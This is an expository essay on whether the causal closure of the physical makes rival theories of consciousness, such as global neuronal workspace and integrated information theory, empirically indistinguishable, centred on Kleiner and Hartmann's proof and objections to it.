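# Can experiments tell apart theories of consciousness that agree about everything physical?

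## How theories of consciousness are tested, and what causal closure says

Scientists who study consciousness try to find out which states of a brain, or of some other system, come with experience. They use "experience" in the sense of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. For example, there is something it is like to see red or to have a sprained ankle. A theory of consciousness is a claim about which physical or functional states go with which experiences, or with any experience at all. Functional states, such as holding a phone number in memory, depend on what a system's parts do, whatever those parts are made of. Researchers have run many experiments to decide between such theories.

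Whether those experiments can succeed depends in part on a thesis from the philosophy of mind called the causal closure of the physical. According to this thesis, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Speech, gestures and brain recordings are all physical, so if the thesis is true, physical causes are enough to produce them. It is then hard to see how an experiment's results could depend on which theory of consciousness is correct.

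### What the theories claim

*Illuminating consciousness*, a review of the field by Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026), covers two of the best-known theories. According to one of them, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when a widespread brain network broadcasts it. Processing stays local and unconscious until the signal passes a certain threshold. The signal then "ignites" and spreads through long-range loops in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part.

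Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience, and in particular from the fact that an experience is a unified whole. Its proponents identify consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure, which is roughly the influence among its parts that would disappear if the system were cut into pieces. They look for consciousness mainly toward the back of the cortex.

According to higher-order theories, a perception is conscious when the person also has a mental state about it, something like a representation of herself as seeing the thing. If her visual system registers a face but she forms no such representation, she sees the face unconsciously.

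These theories concern where and when experience occurs. The positions on what an experience can cause come from philosophy. Suppose someone touches a hot stove, feels pain and pulls the hand away. For an identity theorist, the pain is a physical state of the brain, so it causes whatever that brain state causes, including the movement of the hand. For a functionalist, the pain is whatever state plays a certain role, such as responding to injury and prompting withdrawal. In this person nerve cells fill that role, and the pain moves the hand through them, but in a creature with different tissue something else could fill it.

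Epiphenomenalists hold that events in the brain cause pain and that pain causes nothing physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) recounts that T. H. Huxley, who held the view, compared experience to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive. The example of touching a hot stove partly supports them, because the hand often moves before the pain arrives, so withdrawal does not need pain. But this does not show that pain never causes a hand to move.

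Interactionist dualists think the experience is nonphysical and changes what the body does. Descartes supposed that nonphysical events could cause small changes of shape in the pineal gland. Interactionists therefore have to think that even a physiology textbook that lists every physical cause of the movement leaves out a cause. Identity theorists, functionalists and epiphenomenalists can all accept the textbook's account of the causes, from the nerve endings in the finger to the muscles of the arm, without adding to it.

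### A masking experiment

Visual masking is a standard way of testing theories of consciousness. A participant watches a screen while electrodes on her scalp record her brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A word or a face flashes up, and a different image, the mask, follows, typically within 50 milliseconds. The participant often reports having seen only the mask, although the hidden image can still influence what she does next. If the experimenter sets the timing close to the threshold, she reports seeing the hidden image on some trials and not on others, even though the pair of images is the same.

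After each trial the participant presses one button for "seen" or another for "not seen", and a computer stores the button's signal with the voltages from the scalp. The experimenter then sorts the voltage recordings by button and compares the two groups. Since the screen showed the same thing every time, a difference between the groups is a candidate for a neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for an experience. If a late wave of activity reached the frontal cortex on "seen" trials but not on "not seen" trials, supporters of GNWT would count that as ignition.

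The session has produced two kinds of data, which Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, distinguish by how they are measured. The EEG trace is data about the brain. Reading it requires assumptions about electrodes and amplifiers but none about experience. The button presses serve as a measure of consciousness, which is a procedure for inferring someone's experience from data such as a report, a button press or an eye movement. A button press is itself only a physical event, so to treat it as a sign of experience the experimenter needs a bridging assumption, which is made before the experiment and links experience to some measurable sign of it. In the masking experiment, the assumption is that the participant presses "seen" if, and only if, she experienced the hidden image.

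This assumption can fail because of a slip of the finger or a lapse of memory. It can also fail because what a person experiences may differ from what she is able to report, which Murray and colleagues describe as a standing criticism of such experiments. Proponents of recurrent processing theory, for example, think that local feedback loops within the sensory cortex are enough for conscious perception, without any broadcast. One of them could say that on some "not seen" trials the participant did experience the face briefly, but the experience never reached the systems that control the button. The late frontal wave would then mark the step from experience to report. This interpretation leaves every voltage and button press the same but changes the bridging assumption, and with it the theory that the data seem to favour.

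Instead of a button press, experimenters can use less deliberate responses, such as pupil size, reflexive eye movements, or accuracy when the participant must guess. Like the button press, each of these needs its own bridging assumption, because it is not itself an experience. Kleiner and Hartmann stress that all of these responses are physical events, as are the voltages on the scalp.

### Causal closure and its versions

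Philosophers have worded the thesis of causal closure in several ways. Jaegwon Kim, whom Kleiner and Hartmann quote, wrote that to explain why a physical event occurred, "we never need to go outside of the physical realm". In Frank Jackson's version, the physical sciences, or some natural extension of them, can in principle completely explain every bodily movement, at least as far as indeterminism in physics permits. Pressing a button is a bodily movement, so Jackson's wording applies directly to the masking experiment. In *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, Montero and Papineau (2005) word the thesis in terms of determination instead of explanation. In their version, earlier physical circumstances and physical laws fix every physical event, to the extent that anything does.

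Kleiner and Hartmann derive the same condition on theories from all three wordings. A theory of consciousness comes with a physical account, meaning everything it says or accepts about physical events, including those in brains and recording devices. A theory that obeys closure doesn't change what natural science says about those events. We can apply this test without knowing the full scientific account, because we only need to know whether the theory changes it. By this standard, GNWT, higher-order theories and IIT obey closure, but interactionist dualism does not. IIT obeys it because its mathematics assigns experiences to physical states without changing those states.

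The qualification "so far as it has a cause" is there because of quantum mechanics. Nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays, so the decay has no sufficient cause, physical or otherwise. But the probability of decay does have one, as Papineau (2005) points out in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*. Suppose that physical conditions give an atom a 50 percent chance of decaying within the hour. If a nonphysical act of will made decay more likely, the chance would not be 50 percent, and physical conditions would not have fixed it. A defender of closure therefore extends the thesis to chances, so a dualist can't use quantum randomness to let the will influence outcomes without breaking any law. Montero (2003), in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, is less sure that this extension works in every case. If some quantum events are so random that nothing fixes even their chances, closure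 is only trivially true of them.

The word "sufficient" also matters, because without it the physical cause could be only part of the cause, with a nonphysical mind supplying the rest. But an effect can have a sufficient physical cause and still depend on a nonphysical one. *Closing in on Causal Closure* (Garcia 2014) gives an example in which a brain event causes a nonphysical pain, and the pain causes a grimace. If causation carries through the chain, the brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the grimace, even though the pain helped cause it. To exclude such chains, the closure principle must also require that the physical cause act directly, with no nonphysical link, and entirely by virtue of its physical properties. However, E. J. Lowe argued in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000) that even the strongest closure principles one can plausibly defend are consistent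 with some forms of dualism, on which the mind emerges from the brain and then acts on it.

Even if the wording is strict enough, closure does not by itself exclude additional nonphysical causes, because a sufficient cause need not be the only cause. If a bullet and a bolt of lightning strike a man at the same instant, each can be enough to kill him. Likewise, a nonphysical decision and a brain event might both be sufficient for the same button press. Montero therefore distinguishes ordinary closure from a strong version, on which physical effects have *only* physical causes. Kim at times went further and denied any causation between the physical and the nonphysical, in either direction. That would also rule out epiphenomenalism, which holds that brains cause nonphysical experiences.

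Most philosophers who argue from closure keep the ordinary version of closure and add the premise that physical effects do not systematically have two independent sufficient causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the usual reason is that two separate processes, one from the brain and one from the soul, would otherwise have to converge on the same movement every time anyone acts. A bullet and lightning may occasionally strike the same person at once by accident, but a coincidence that accompanied every action would need a mechanism to keep the two causes in step, and Papineau finds no plausible candidate. Given this premise, any experience that moves a hand must be physical, or at least depend on the physical so closely that the two are not really independent. Identity theorists say that experience is physical, many functionalists say that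 it depends on the physical in this way, and epiphenomenalists avoid the choice by denying that experience moves anything.

The extra premise matters little for experiments, however. If a button press has a sufficient physical cause, it would have happened with or without a second, nonphysical cause. A dualist who thinks the press has both causes therefore expects the same button presses as a physicalist.

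### The evidence for closure

Closure is an empirical claim, and its relation to the conservation of energy is less simple than people often assume. In Descartes's physics the conserved quantity was mass times speed, regardless of direction, so a mind could change a particle's direction without violating the law. Leibniz's stricter laws of impact did imply closure. Newton then allowed forces that act without contact and did not limit what kinds there could be, and his followers added magnetic and chemical forces and, for living things, vital and mental ones. According to Papineau, even the modern law of energy conservation, established by the mid-nineteenth century, required only that such forces return any energy they take.

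A more recent argument further weakens the appeal to conservation. Physicists expect energy to be conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) argues that a mind acting on matter would break this symmetry, so the interactionist has no reason to expect conservation, and insisting on it assumes what is in dispute. Gibb separately objects that Papineau's own argument from conservation assumes, among other things, that nothing can redistribute energy and momentum within a system without supplying some, which a dualist can deny.

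The better evidence comes from past research. Physicists have traced many apparently special forces back to a few fundamental ones, which gives some reason to expect that any mental force could be traced back to them too. Physiologists have studied nerves, muscles and the chemistry of cells for a century and a half and have found only familiar physical forces at work. If a special mental force moved bodies, we would expect researchers to have found it by now. Montero and Papineau present this as an ordinary induction, as fallible as any other.

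Montero, writing alone two years earlier, questioned how far the induction reaches. She compared the physiologist to someone who has never seen a cat in the alley behind her house but has walked there only by day. Physiologists look for bodily causes of bodily movements, so they might miss a mental force even if there were one. She also noted that it is easier to show that movements need physical causes than to show that physical causes are enough. The reply in the later joint paper is that no other method of investigation has found an irreducibly mental cause either. Introspection may acquaint people with mental causes, but it does not show that those causes are anything more than brain events.

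Buhler (2020), in *No Good Arguments for Causal Closure*, objects that the evidence comes from puzzles scientists have already solved by looking for physical causes, which may not be typical of the puzzles that remain, including consciousness. One could equally infer from the unsolved puzzles that physics is not causally closed. Buhler grants that this inference would be hasty, but thinks the usual one is just as hasty. That seems too strong, because an unsolved problem is weak evidence of a nonphysical cause, whereas many of the solved ones concern the tissue where a mental force would have to act. Garcia's doubt is harder to dismiss. Physicists can apply conservation laws to unexplored regions of space because those laws are so well established, but neuroscience has no comparably established principles to apply to the unexplored parts of the brain.

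Causal closure also faces more abstract worries. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* discusses the view, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, that fundamental physics contains no causation. If that is right, the successes of physics are an awkward basis for a thesis about causes. The meaning of "physical" is also unclear. Gabbani (2013), in *The Causal Closure of What?*, sets out a dilemma due to Carl Hempel. If the word refers to present-day physics, closure is probably false, because present-day physics is incomplete. If it refers to some ideal future physics, nobody knows what the thesis means, and that physics might even include consciousness among its basic ingredients. Montero and Papineau answer by taking "physical" to mean "not fundamentally mental", which gives closure a definite meaning that a dualist can reject.

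Experiments on consciousness do not require causal closure to hold for every physical event, a claim that does go beyond this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on mental causation notes that closure can be restricted to effects within the human body and still bear on the mind. Laboratory experiments would also need it to hold for screens, electrodes and computers, where hardly anyone suspects a nonphysical influence. The physiological evidence bears directly on this restricted thesis, although Garcia's point about the unexplored brain still applies.

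Suppose closure holds for everything in the masking experiment: the participant's eyes, brain and finger, the electrodes on her scalp, and the disk that stores the data. Supporters of GNWT, IIT and higher-order theories can all accept the same physical account of the session, from the flash of the hidden image to the last stored byte. They disagree about what the participant experienced and which events in her brain accompanied the experience. The question is whether anything on the disk could have been different if a different one of these theories were true. Kleiner and Hartmann offer a proof that no experiment can settle a disagreement of this kind.

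## The proof that closure makes all theories predict the same data

Kleiner and Hartmann argue that a measurement result must be stored or transmitted before anyone can analyse it, and that whatever stores or transmits it is in a physical state. If two theories agree about every physical state, they also agree about the stored or transmitted data, and therefore about the results. Michael Pauen raised a similar problem in 2000 and 2006 for dualists about mental properties and for epiphenomenalists. The newer proof covers every theory that satisfies closure, including theories on which experience is itself physical.

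### An experiment with 100 trials

In a hypothetical experiment, a participant completes 100 trials of the masking task with a face as the hidden image. She presses a button if she saw the face. Her visual cortex responds to it on every trial. On 60 trials her frontal cortex also becomes active, and she presses the button on exactly those trials. A computer saves the button presses and brain recordings to a hard disk.

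Suppose that according to theory A, the visual activity is enough for her to experience the face, while according to theory B, her frontal cortex must be active too. If A is true, she saw the face 100 times but didn't report it 40 of those times. If B is true, she saw it 60 times and reported it every time.

| | If theory A is true | If theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with visual activity | 100 | 100 |
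| Trials with frontal activity | 60 | 60 |
| Button presses | 60 | 60 |
| Experiences of the face | 100 | 60 |

The theories differ only in the last row, by 40 experiences, and nothing on the disk corresponds to that row. Supporters of A accept the same nerve signals to the finger as everyone else, and those signals produce 60 presses. They do not think that the 40 unreported experiences affected the finger in a way that physiologists would have missed.

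According to A, she saw the face 100 times, but A predicts 100 presses only if we add the bridging assumption that she presses the button if, and only if, she experienced the face. Supporters of A have already accepted a physical account that contains 60 presses. If that account and A are both true, the bridging assumption is false. They could keep the assumption only by changing the physical account, which closure rules out.

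Further measurements do not help if both sides expect the same readings. Suppose the experimenter suppresses the frontal activity with a magnetic pulse, and the presses stop. A supporter of B concludes that the pulse removed the experience, while a supporter of A concludes that it removed only the report. If the experimenter measures pupil size instead, both sides accept the same physical explanation for whether the pupils widen. Examples alone cannot show that *every* experiment would fail in this way, so we need a general proof.

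### Physical events and possible results

For any theory of consciousness T, let P(T) be the set of physical events that occur in the actual world according to T. Physical events are the kind that natural scientists study, such as neurons firing or a finger moving. The description of each event in P(T) can include its properties and its relations to other events. In the example, P(A) and P(B) both include the 60 button presses.

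Let N be the set of physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines. The definitions here are Kleiner and Hartmann's, but the symbols are different. N includes whatever follows from natural science, even if nobody has worked it out yet, so nobody could write N down in full, and parts of it may be unknowable. The proof still works because it treats N as a variable and uses only a theory's relation to it. Some descriptions in N may be indeterministic, so the proof does not require deterministic physics.

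A theory T obeys closure if and only if there is an embedding of P(T) in N. An embedding is a one-to-one function that pairs each description in P(T) with a description in N of the same event. The paired descriptions must match in content but may use different vocabularies. For example, a supporter of GNWT might write that the workspace ignited, where a physiologist would list cells and firing rates. N can contain much that T leaves out, such as the chemistry of the participant's liver. But if T includes a physical event that has no partner in N, no embedding exists and T violates closure. Let P′(T) be the translated version of P(T). If T obeys closure, P′(T) lies wholly inside N.

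For a given experiment, let O(T) be the set of all data sets that could result according to a theory T. This set usually has many members, because experiments involve many systems and some indeterminism. A result in O(T) raises the probability of T, while a result outside it lowers that probability or, for a follower of Karl Popper, falsifies T. Kleiner and Hartmann require only that, for at least some experiments, one can derive from a scientific theory which results may occur. They do not rely on any particular philosophy of testing.

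Two theories are *empirically indistinguishable* if they allow exactly the same possible results in every experiment to which both apply. If the possible results differ in even one experiment, that experiment could produce a result that fits one theory and not the other. Philosophers of science also use a stronger relation, *empirical equivalence*, which requires the theories to apply to exactly the same experiments as well. A theory of human vision and a theory of both human and octopus vision could be indistinguishable but not equivalent, because only the second applies to experiments on octopuses.

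This definition covers which results are possible, but not how probable they are. If two theories allowed the same results but gave them different probabilities, enough trials could tell the theories apart. A and B give the same probabilities, because the chances of physical events are part of the physical account that both theories share. If physics gives each press a 60 percent chance, supporters of both theories accept that figure.

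### From physical events to data

Researchers normally derive O(T) from a theory using approximations and auxiliary assumptions, including bridging assumptions. Kleiner and Hartmann derive the same set without any of these, by asking what it takes for a device to hold data.

A thin magnetic film covers the platter of a hard disk. The film consists of many tiny regions in a fixed order, each magnetised in one of two directions. The drive's head writes data by setting these directions and reads data by sensing them. The data is the pattern of directions, so two copies of a disk cannot hold different data unless at least one region is magnetised differently. The direction of each region's magnetisation is a physical fact that electromagnetic theory covers. The existence of a certain pattern at a certain time is therefore a physical event, and this event determines the data.

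The same holds for simpler media. If the experimenter keeps a tally on paper, the distribution of ink molecules determines the data. If the participant calls out "seen" and nobody writes it down, the data is in the changes of air pressure that make up the sound. Even the cable between the button and the computer briefly stores the press. Kleiner and Hartmann also include introspection. If a scientist looks inward to find out whether she saw a face, she has to write down her finding or tell someone before it can help other scientists choose between theories, and it is then also stored in ink or sound.

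This step does not assume closure, since it allows the full cause of the magnetic pattern to be physical, nonphysical or a mixture. Even if Descartes was right and a soul moved the participant's finger, the disk would still record the press as a magnetic pattern. An interactionist dualist can therefore accept everything so far.

Kleiner and Hartmann use a function, d, to express how data depend on physical events. It takes a set of physical events and returns the set of data sets that the storage device could hold if those were the events of the actual world. A function gives exactly one output for each input, and in this sense the events determine the data. If the events are partly random, the output contains several possible data sets, but the input still fixes which ones. The function accepts any logically possible set of events, so that we can apply it even to a theory that is wrong about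 the world. If the device would not exist given the input events, the output is the empty set.

A disk also holds files that have nothing to do with the experiment, so let d cover only the part of storage that contains the measurement results. The results that a theory allows are then the ones that its physical events would put in storage:

O(T) = d(P(T))

For theory A, the function selects the results file's magnetic patterns from P(A) and returns a record of 60 presses and 40 trials without a press.

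The proof also needs two conditions on the function. The first is that translation makes no difference to the data:

d(P′(T)) = d(P(T))

Whether we describe the session in the vocabulary of GNWT or in that of cell physiology, the same record is on the disk.

The second condition is that adding further detail makes no difference. If a set of events X lies inside a larger set Y, and X includes the events that make up the storage device, then:

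d(X) = d(Y)

Suppose X describes everything in the laboratory during the session, and Y adds the traffic outside. The results file is the same in both. This requires X to include whatever determines the data, so a description that mentioned the disk but left out the directions of its magnetic regions would not be enough. It also requires that Y add to X without changing anything in it.

### The theorem

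Take two theories, A and B, that both obey closure, and any experiment to which both apply. Both must be committed to the existence of the storage device, because a theory without it would rule out the experiment. The device therefore appears in P(A) and in P(B), and it also appears in the translated sets P′(A) and P′(B), since translation does not change the content of a description. The rest of the proof is a chain of equalities:

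d(P(A)) = d(P′(A)) = d(N) = d(P′(B)) = d(P(B))

The first equality is the condition on translation, applied to A. The second follows from the condition on added detail, because A obeys closure and P′(A) therefore lies inside N. The last two equalities hold for B for the same reasons, read from right to left. Since a theory's allowed results are the ones its physical events put in storage, the two ends of the chain give:

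O(A) = O(B)

We could have chosen any experiment to which both A and B apply, so the two theories allow the same results in every such experiment and are empirically indistinguishable. We assumed only that A and B obey closure, so all theories that obey closure are empirically indistinguishable, however they differ about experience.

In the example, N contains 60 presses. Each theory's physical events are in N, so each theory predicts 60 presses on the disk. The 40 disputed experiences don't affect the calculation, because d takes only physical events as input. An identity theorist would object that an experience *is* a physical event. But that event is then in N under its physical description, and supporters of the rival theory agree that it occurs, denying only that it is an experience.

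The chain of equalities fails if one of the theories violates closure. Suppose that, according to a theory C, experience itself acts on the nerve cells that control the finger and produces ten presses that have no sufficient physical cause. P(C) contains 70 presses, and ten of them have no partner in N, so no embedding exists and the second equality fails for C. C predicts 70 presses on the disk, while A and B predict 60, and an experimenter can find out which number is right by counting. The theorem therefore concerns only comparisons among theories that leave the physical account as it is, and it does not imply that theories of consciousness are untestable in general.

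### From a claim about the world to a claim about theories

Causal closure is a claim about the world, but the theorem uses an epistemic version, which is about the content of theories. Kleiner and Hartmann need an argument from the first to the second, because otherwise someone could believe in causal closure and ignore the theorem.

They begin with Kim and Jackson's conclusion that natural science can in principle explain any physical event that has an explanation. A theory can also predict an event without explaining it, so they widen the principle to say that if anything explains, predicts or determines a physical event, natural science can do so too, now or eventually. Any physical event that a theory of consciousness explains, predicts or determines must therefore be one that natural science can also explain, predict or determine. If the theory replaced, altered or added to the scientific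 account, it would be committed to physical events beyond the reach of natural science, contrary to the principle. So every event in P(T) has a counterpart in N, which is what an embedding requires. Montero and Papineau's version gives the same result in fewer steps, because it is already worded in terms of determination.

Kleiner and Hartmann add in a footnote that this reasoning works only with a suitable meaning of "physical". Suppose someone proposes a consciousness field that pushes on neurons, and calls the field physical. Every movement of the finger would then have a sufficient physical cause, so causal closure would technically hold. But the field would have effects that the physical sciences do not explain, and the theory would change the scientific account. The epistemic version therefore follows from causal closure only if "physical" excludes new entities of this kind.

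The step holds even if scientists cannot yet explain the events in question and never will in practice. The theorem covers the view that conscious states are weakly emergent, which means that physical laws determine them but the brain is too complex for anyone to derive them. Strong emergentists think that new causes appear at the level of the whole brain and do not reduce to fundamental physical laws. Their theories change the account of physical events, so the theorem does not apply to them.

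### Which theories the proof covers

The proof covers nearly every theory that consciousness researchers test. Kleiner and Hartmann list GNWT, higher-order theories, attention schema theory and theories based on predictive processing. According to attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and people claim to be aware because of that model. Predictive processing is the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. More generally, their list also includes every functionalist, identity and epiphenomenalist theory.

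The theorem also covers illusionism, which denies that people have experiences of the kind they seem to have and tries to explain why they believe they do. Illusionists posit no further fact about experience that an experiment could miss, but Kleiner and Hartmann's definition of a theory of consciousness includes anything that researchers test, compare or derive in experiments on consciousness, whatever it implies about the reality of experience.

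The theorem also covers IIT, because the mathematics of IIT only assigns experiences to physical states. In the 100-trial experiment, a proponent of IIT would take the recorded brain activity as given and use it to work out what the participant experienced.

Besides strong emergentism, the exceptions include interactionist dualism and theories that change how physical states develop over time. Kleiner and Hartmann's example of such a theory is a 2021 proposal by David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen, which explores the idea that consciousness triggers the collapse of the wave function. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of several possible states, and on some interpretations a physical process called collapse leaves only one of them. When and where a collapse happens makes a physical difference, so such a theory has its own physical consequences. Kleiner and Hartmann also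 hold that their result does not apply to theories of temperature or life.

Experiments can still show that a supporter of one of the covered theories was wrong about the brain. If supporters of B had predicted frontal activity before every press, recordings of presses without it would have refuted that prediction. The definition would then count B as violating closure, because the predicted activity has no counterpart in N, even though B's supporters never meant to challenge physics. Kleiner and Hartmann allow for such cases and accept that experiments can expose false claims about physical events. But if the proof is right, when two theories agree about the physical events and disagree about which of them go with experience, experiments cannot settle that disagreement.

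Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, notes that researchers do not usually take today's neuroscientific theories to posit any change in how the brain works. The only way to test a theory that posits no such change is to compare the experience it predicts with the experience inferred from a measure of consciousness. The comparison in the 100-trial example is therefore the normal case in current research.

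### What "unscientific" means, and what follows for practice

Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem reads, in full, "The closure of the physical is unscientific." They define "unscientific" narrowly, as describing an assumption which implies that any two different theories that obey it are empirically indistinguishable. They use this label because no experiment could decide between such theories, so research that depends on experiments could make no progress on their differences. They call this a weak condition and do not offer it as a general test for telling science from non-science. An assumption that does not meet this definition could still be unscientific for some other reason.

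An assumption can also be unscientific in this sense and true. The proof does not weaken the physiological evidence for closure, which does not depend on any theory of consciousness. If closure is true, the theorem implies that experiments cannot answer some questions about consciousness, which would be disappointing but is no reason to think closure false. One can accept that experiments cannot distinguish between theories that obey closure without calling closure unscientific.

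Researchers nevertheless run experiments to decide between such theories, and Kleiner and Hartmann offer two readings of this practice. On the first, researchers tacitly set closure aside in the laboratory and assume that physical events, above all reports, depend on which theory is true. An experimenter who expects 100 presses if A is true is treating the experience of the face as a cause of the presses. She should then make this part of the theory, and explain how the experience causes a press and what would have happened without it. On the second reading, researchers do hold to closure, and their conclusions from the results are in doubt. The 60 presses would then favour neither A nor B, and a paper that reported them as evidence for B would be mistaken.

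The second reading is much more damaging because it affects published results, whereas the first means that better theories are needed. Kleiner and Hartmann do not choose between them, but conclude that either way researchers must give up closure in both theory and experiment. A theory of consciousness must explain how consciousness determines reports and other measures of consciousness, so it has to make claims within the domain of natural science.

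They write that consciousness may be "physical or otherwise", so this is not an argument for dualism. Kleiner is more definite in his dissertation. His target is a "closure paradigm", the habit of taking a neuroscientific account of the brain as a fixed input and then adding an explanation of consciousness that changes nothing in it. To escape the problem, he argues, consciousness must affect how the brain develops over time, beyond what the neuroscientific model already contains. This arguably requires consciousness to have causal powers, but he adds that these "need not be extra-physical". Consciousness could be a physical process in the brain that the model left out.

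That suggestion fits the closure paradigm better than the theorem. A neuroscientific model can be incomplete, and two theories could then fill the gap with different physical processes and predict different reports. But N contains everything natural science determines, including what scientists have not yet discovered. A physical process that today's models leave out would belong to N, so a theory that correctly described it would still obey closure. Experiments could test that theory against today's model, but once its supporters and their rivals agreed about the process, their theories would predict the same data, as A and B do.

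Kleiner and Hartmann have softened their presentation of the result. In September 2021 they released the paper as *The Closure of the Physical is Unscientific*. They wrote in the abstract that closure implies that no experiment can distinguish between two theories that obey it, and that the paradigm behind "most of the experiments conducted to date" is fundamentally flawed. In February 2023 they gave the paper its current title, *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*. In the new abstract they mention "surprising implications that conflict with scientific practice" and refer to "many experiments" instead of "most of the experiments". They also describe the result as a challenge to anyone who hopes to base a functionalist or identity theory on empirical observations. But they did not weaken the wording of the theorem, and Kleiner kept the word "unscientific" in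 the theorem when he reprinted the paper in his dissertation.

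## Objections to the proof

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Kleiner and Hartmann's proof. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites it only in passing, to suggest that current theories' conflicting predictions may have deeper causes, such as incompatibility with physical principles. Critics could still raise several obvious objections, some of which Kleiner and Hartmann answer in advance.

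### Rival theories disagree about the brain

A neuroscientist would probably point out that supporters of different theories of consciousness disagree about physical events in the brain as well as about experience. Supporters of GNWT expect the prefrontal cortex to carry information about whatever a person consciously sees, while supporters of IIT expect areas at the back of the cortex to be enough. The Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration that tested predictions from both camps, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (2025) that the prefrontal cortex represented certain aspects of experience only to a limited degree, which challenges GNWT. So an experiment can apparently produce a result that supporters of one theory expected and supporters of another did not.

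Under Kleiner and Hartmann's definition, a theory that makes a false claim about the brain does not obey closure, so experiments that expose such claims don't threaten their theorem. This definition is stricter than it sounds, because a researcher who says her theory changes nothing in physics usually means that she will accept whatever physiologists find. Her theory meets the definition only if everything it implies about the brain is also true, and nobody can check that until the physiology of the brain is fully known.

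N, the set of physical events that natural science determines, is fixed but largely unknown. For example, there is one true account of how the frontal cortex responds to a masked face. Today's theories are partly guesses about such details, which nobody has worked out yet, and experiments can settle which guesses are right. The theorem concerns the disagreement that remains once all of them are settled, and research has not reached that stage.

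Settling the bets would give us evidence about experience only if we add the bridging assumption that people who press "seen" have seen something. Suppose the recordings in the 100-trial experiment showed ten presses with no frontal activity. A stubborn supporter of theory B could still claim that the participant does not see the face without frontal activity, by saying that on those ten trials she pressed the button without having seen anything. That would be hard to believe, but only because we make that assumption.

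A rule proposed in *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) applies here. A successful prediction supports a claim only if its failure would have counted against that claim. According to Chis-Ciure, if the Cogitate prediction about connections between brain areas had failed, this would have counted against each theory's proposal about where in the brain consciousness occurs, but not against its mathematical or computational core, so a success could not support the core either. The Cogitate researchers also assumed that participants consciously perceived every stimulus, whatever their task, and checked this in a separate control experiment. No result of the main test could therefore have shown that someone failed to see a stimulus.

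Even the physical side of such a test may not single out one theory. In *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, Negro counts a result as a severe test of a hypothesis if it is very probable when the hypothesis is true and very improbable when it is false. Higher-order theorists, like supporters of GNWT, expect frontal involvement, and supporters of recurrent processing theory, like those of IIT, think that areas at the back of the brain are enough. Finding the information in either place would therefore be fairly probable even if the corresponding theory, GNWT or IIT, were false. Negro still considers the experiment informative because it pressures both camps to adjust their theories.

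A more technical doubt is whether the proof assumes enough. Kleiner and Hartmann require proponents of each theory to accept that the storage device exists, but the function d cannot return a definite record without a particular pattern on the device. Accepting that a disk exists does not commit anyone to a particular pattern on it. For example, someone who claims only that visual activity is enough for an experience of a face has made no claim about fingers, buttons or magnetic regions.

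Suppose that theory A does not specify on which trials the participant presses, so it allows every possible record, from no presses to 100. Suppose also that theory B includes the true statement that the participant presses on exactly the 60 trials with frontal activity. Both theories make only true claims about physical events, so both have an embedding in N and obey closure. But A allows many results and B allows only one, so O(A) and O(B) differ. The proof as it stands does not cover this pair.

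The gap is easy to close. Both theories allow the record that actually occurs, so it refutes neither. B's more precise prediction counts somewhat in its favor, but supporters of A can adopt the same statement about presses without changing their view of what the participant experienced. Kleiner and Hartmann say that some theories "simply adopt whatever natural science says about physical events". If we add the whole of N to A and to B, both predict d(N), and the proof needs only one step, which is that theories containing the same complete physical account also contain the same data. This result is less surprising than the original theorem, but it is very hard to deny, and it is enough for the argument about experiments.

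### What a button press is worth as evidence

The repaired theorem still compares theories differently from the way experimenters do. Negro points out, following Pierre Duhem, W. V. Quine and Imre Lakatos, that a theory's core claims yield predictions only together with auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, we can infer only that something in the combination is false. In consciousness research the combination includes a bridging assumption, and once we add one, A and B no longer seem to predict the same thing.

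Suppose the participant presses the button with probability 0.95 if she experienced the face and with probability 0.05 if she did not. According to A, she experienced it on all 100 trials, and according to B, on only the 60 with frontal activity. We can then calculate how probable the outcome of a single trial of each kind is under each theory.

| | Each of the 60 trials with a press | Each of the 40 trials without a press |
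|---|---|---|
| Probability of this outcome if A is true | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of this outcome if B is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Odds in favour of B | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The presses favour neither side, but each trial without a press favours B by 19 to 1. If the trials are independent, the odds multiply, so the 40 trials together favour B by 19⁴⁰ to 1, which is more than 10⁵¹ to 1.

Now suppose we also know the physiology. On those 40 trials the frontal cortex stayed quiet and no signal to press reached the finger. Given those facts, the probability that she did not press is practically 1 under either theory, and the odds are 1 to 1 on every trial.

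Both calculations are correct, but they use different information. The figure of 0.05 is the chance that someone who saw the face fails to press when we know nothing else about the trial. It stops applying once we know that no signal reached the finger. Whether the physiology also cancels the evidence for B depends on how much we trusted reports before we learned about it.

An experimenter might begin by thinking A and B equally probable. On either theory, she might give a probability of 90 percent to the assumption that presses follow experience in the proportions above, and 10 percent to a rival assumption that presses follow *frontal activity* in those proportions, whatever the participant experiences. If B is true, the two assumptions predict the same presses, because experience and frontal activity occur on the same trials. If A is true, the first assumption makes 40 trials without a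 press almost impossible, while the rival makes them as probable as B does. A therefore remains credible only in combination with the rival assumption. Because that assumption had a probability of 10 percent, the final odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of B.

The resulting ratio is far smaller than 10⁵¹ to 1, and a thousand more trials would barely change it. Nearly all of the support for B comes from the experimenter's initial confidence in reports. A supporter of A might reply that if A is true, reports were bound to depend on frontal activity. He would give the rival assumption a probability of 100 percent from the start, so for him the experiment would favour neither theory.

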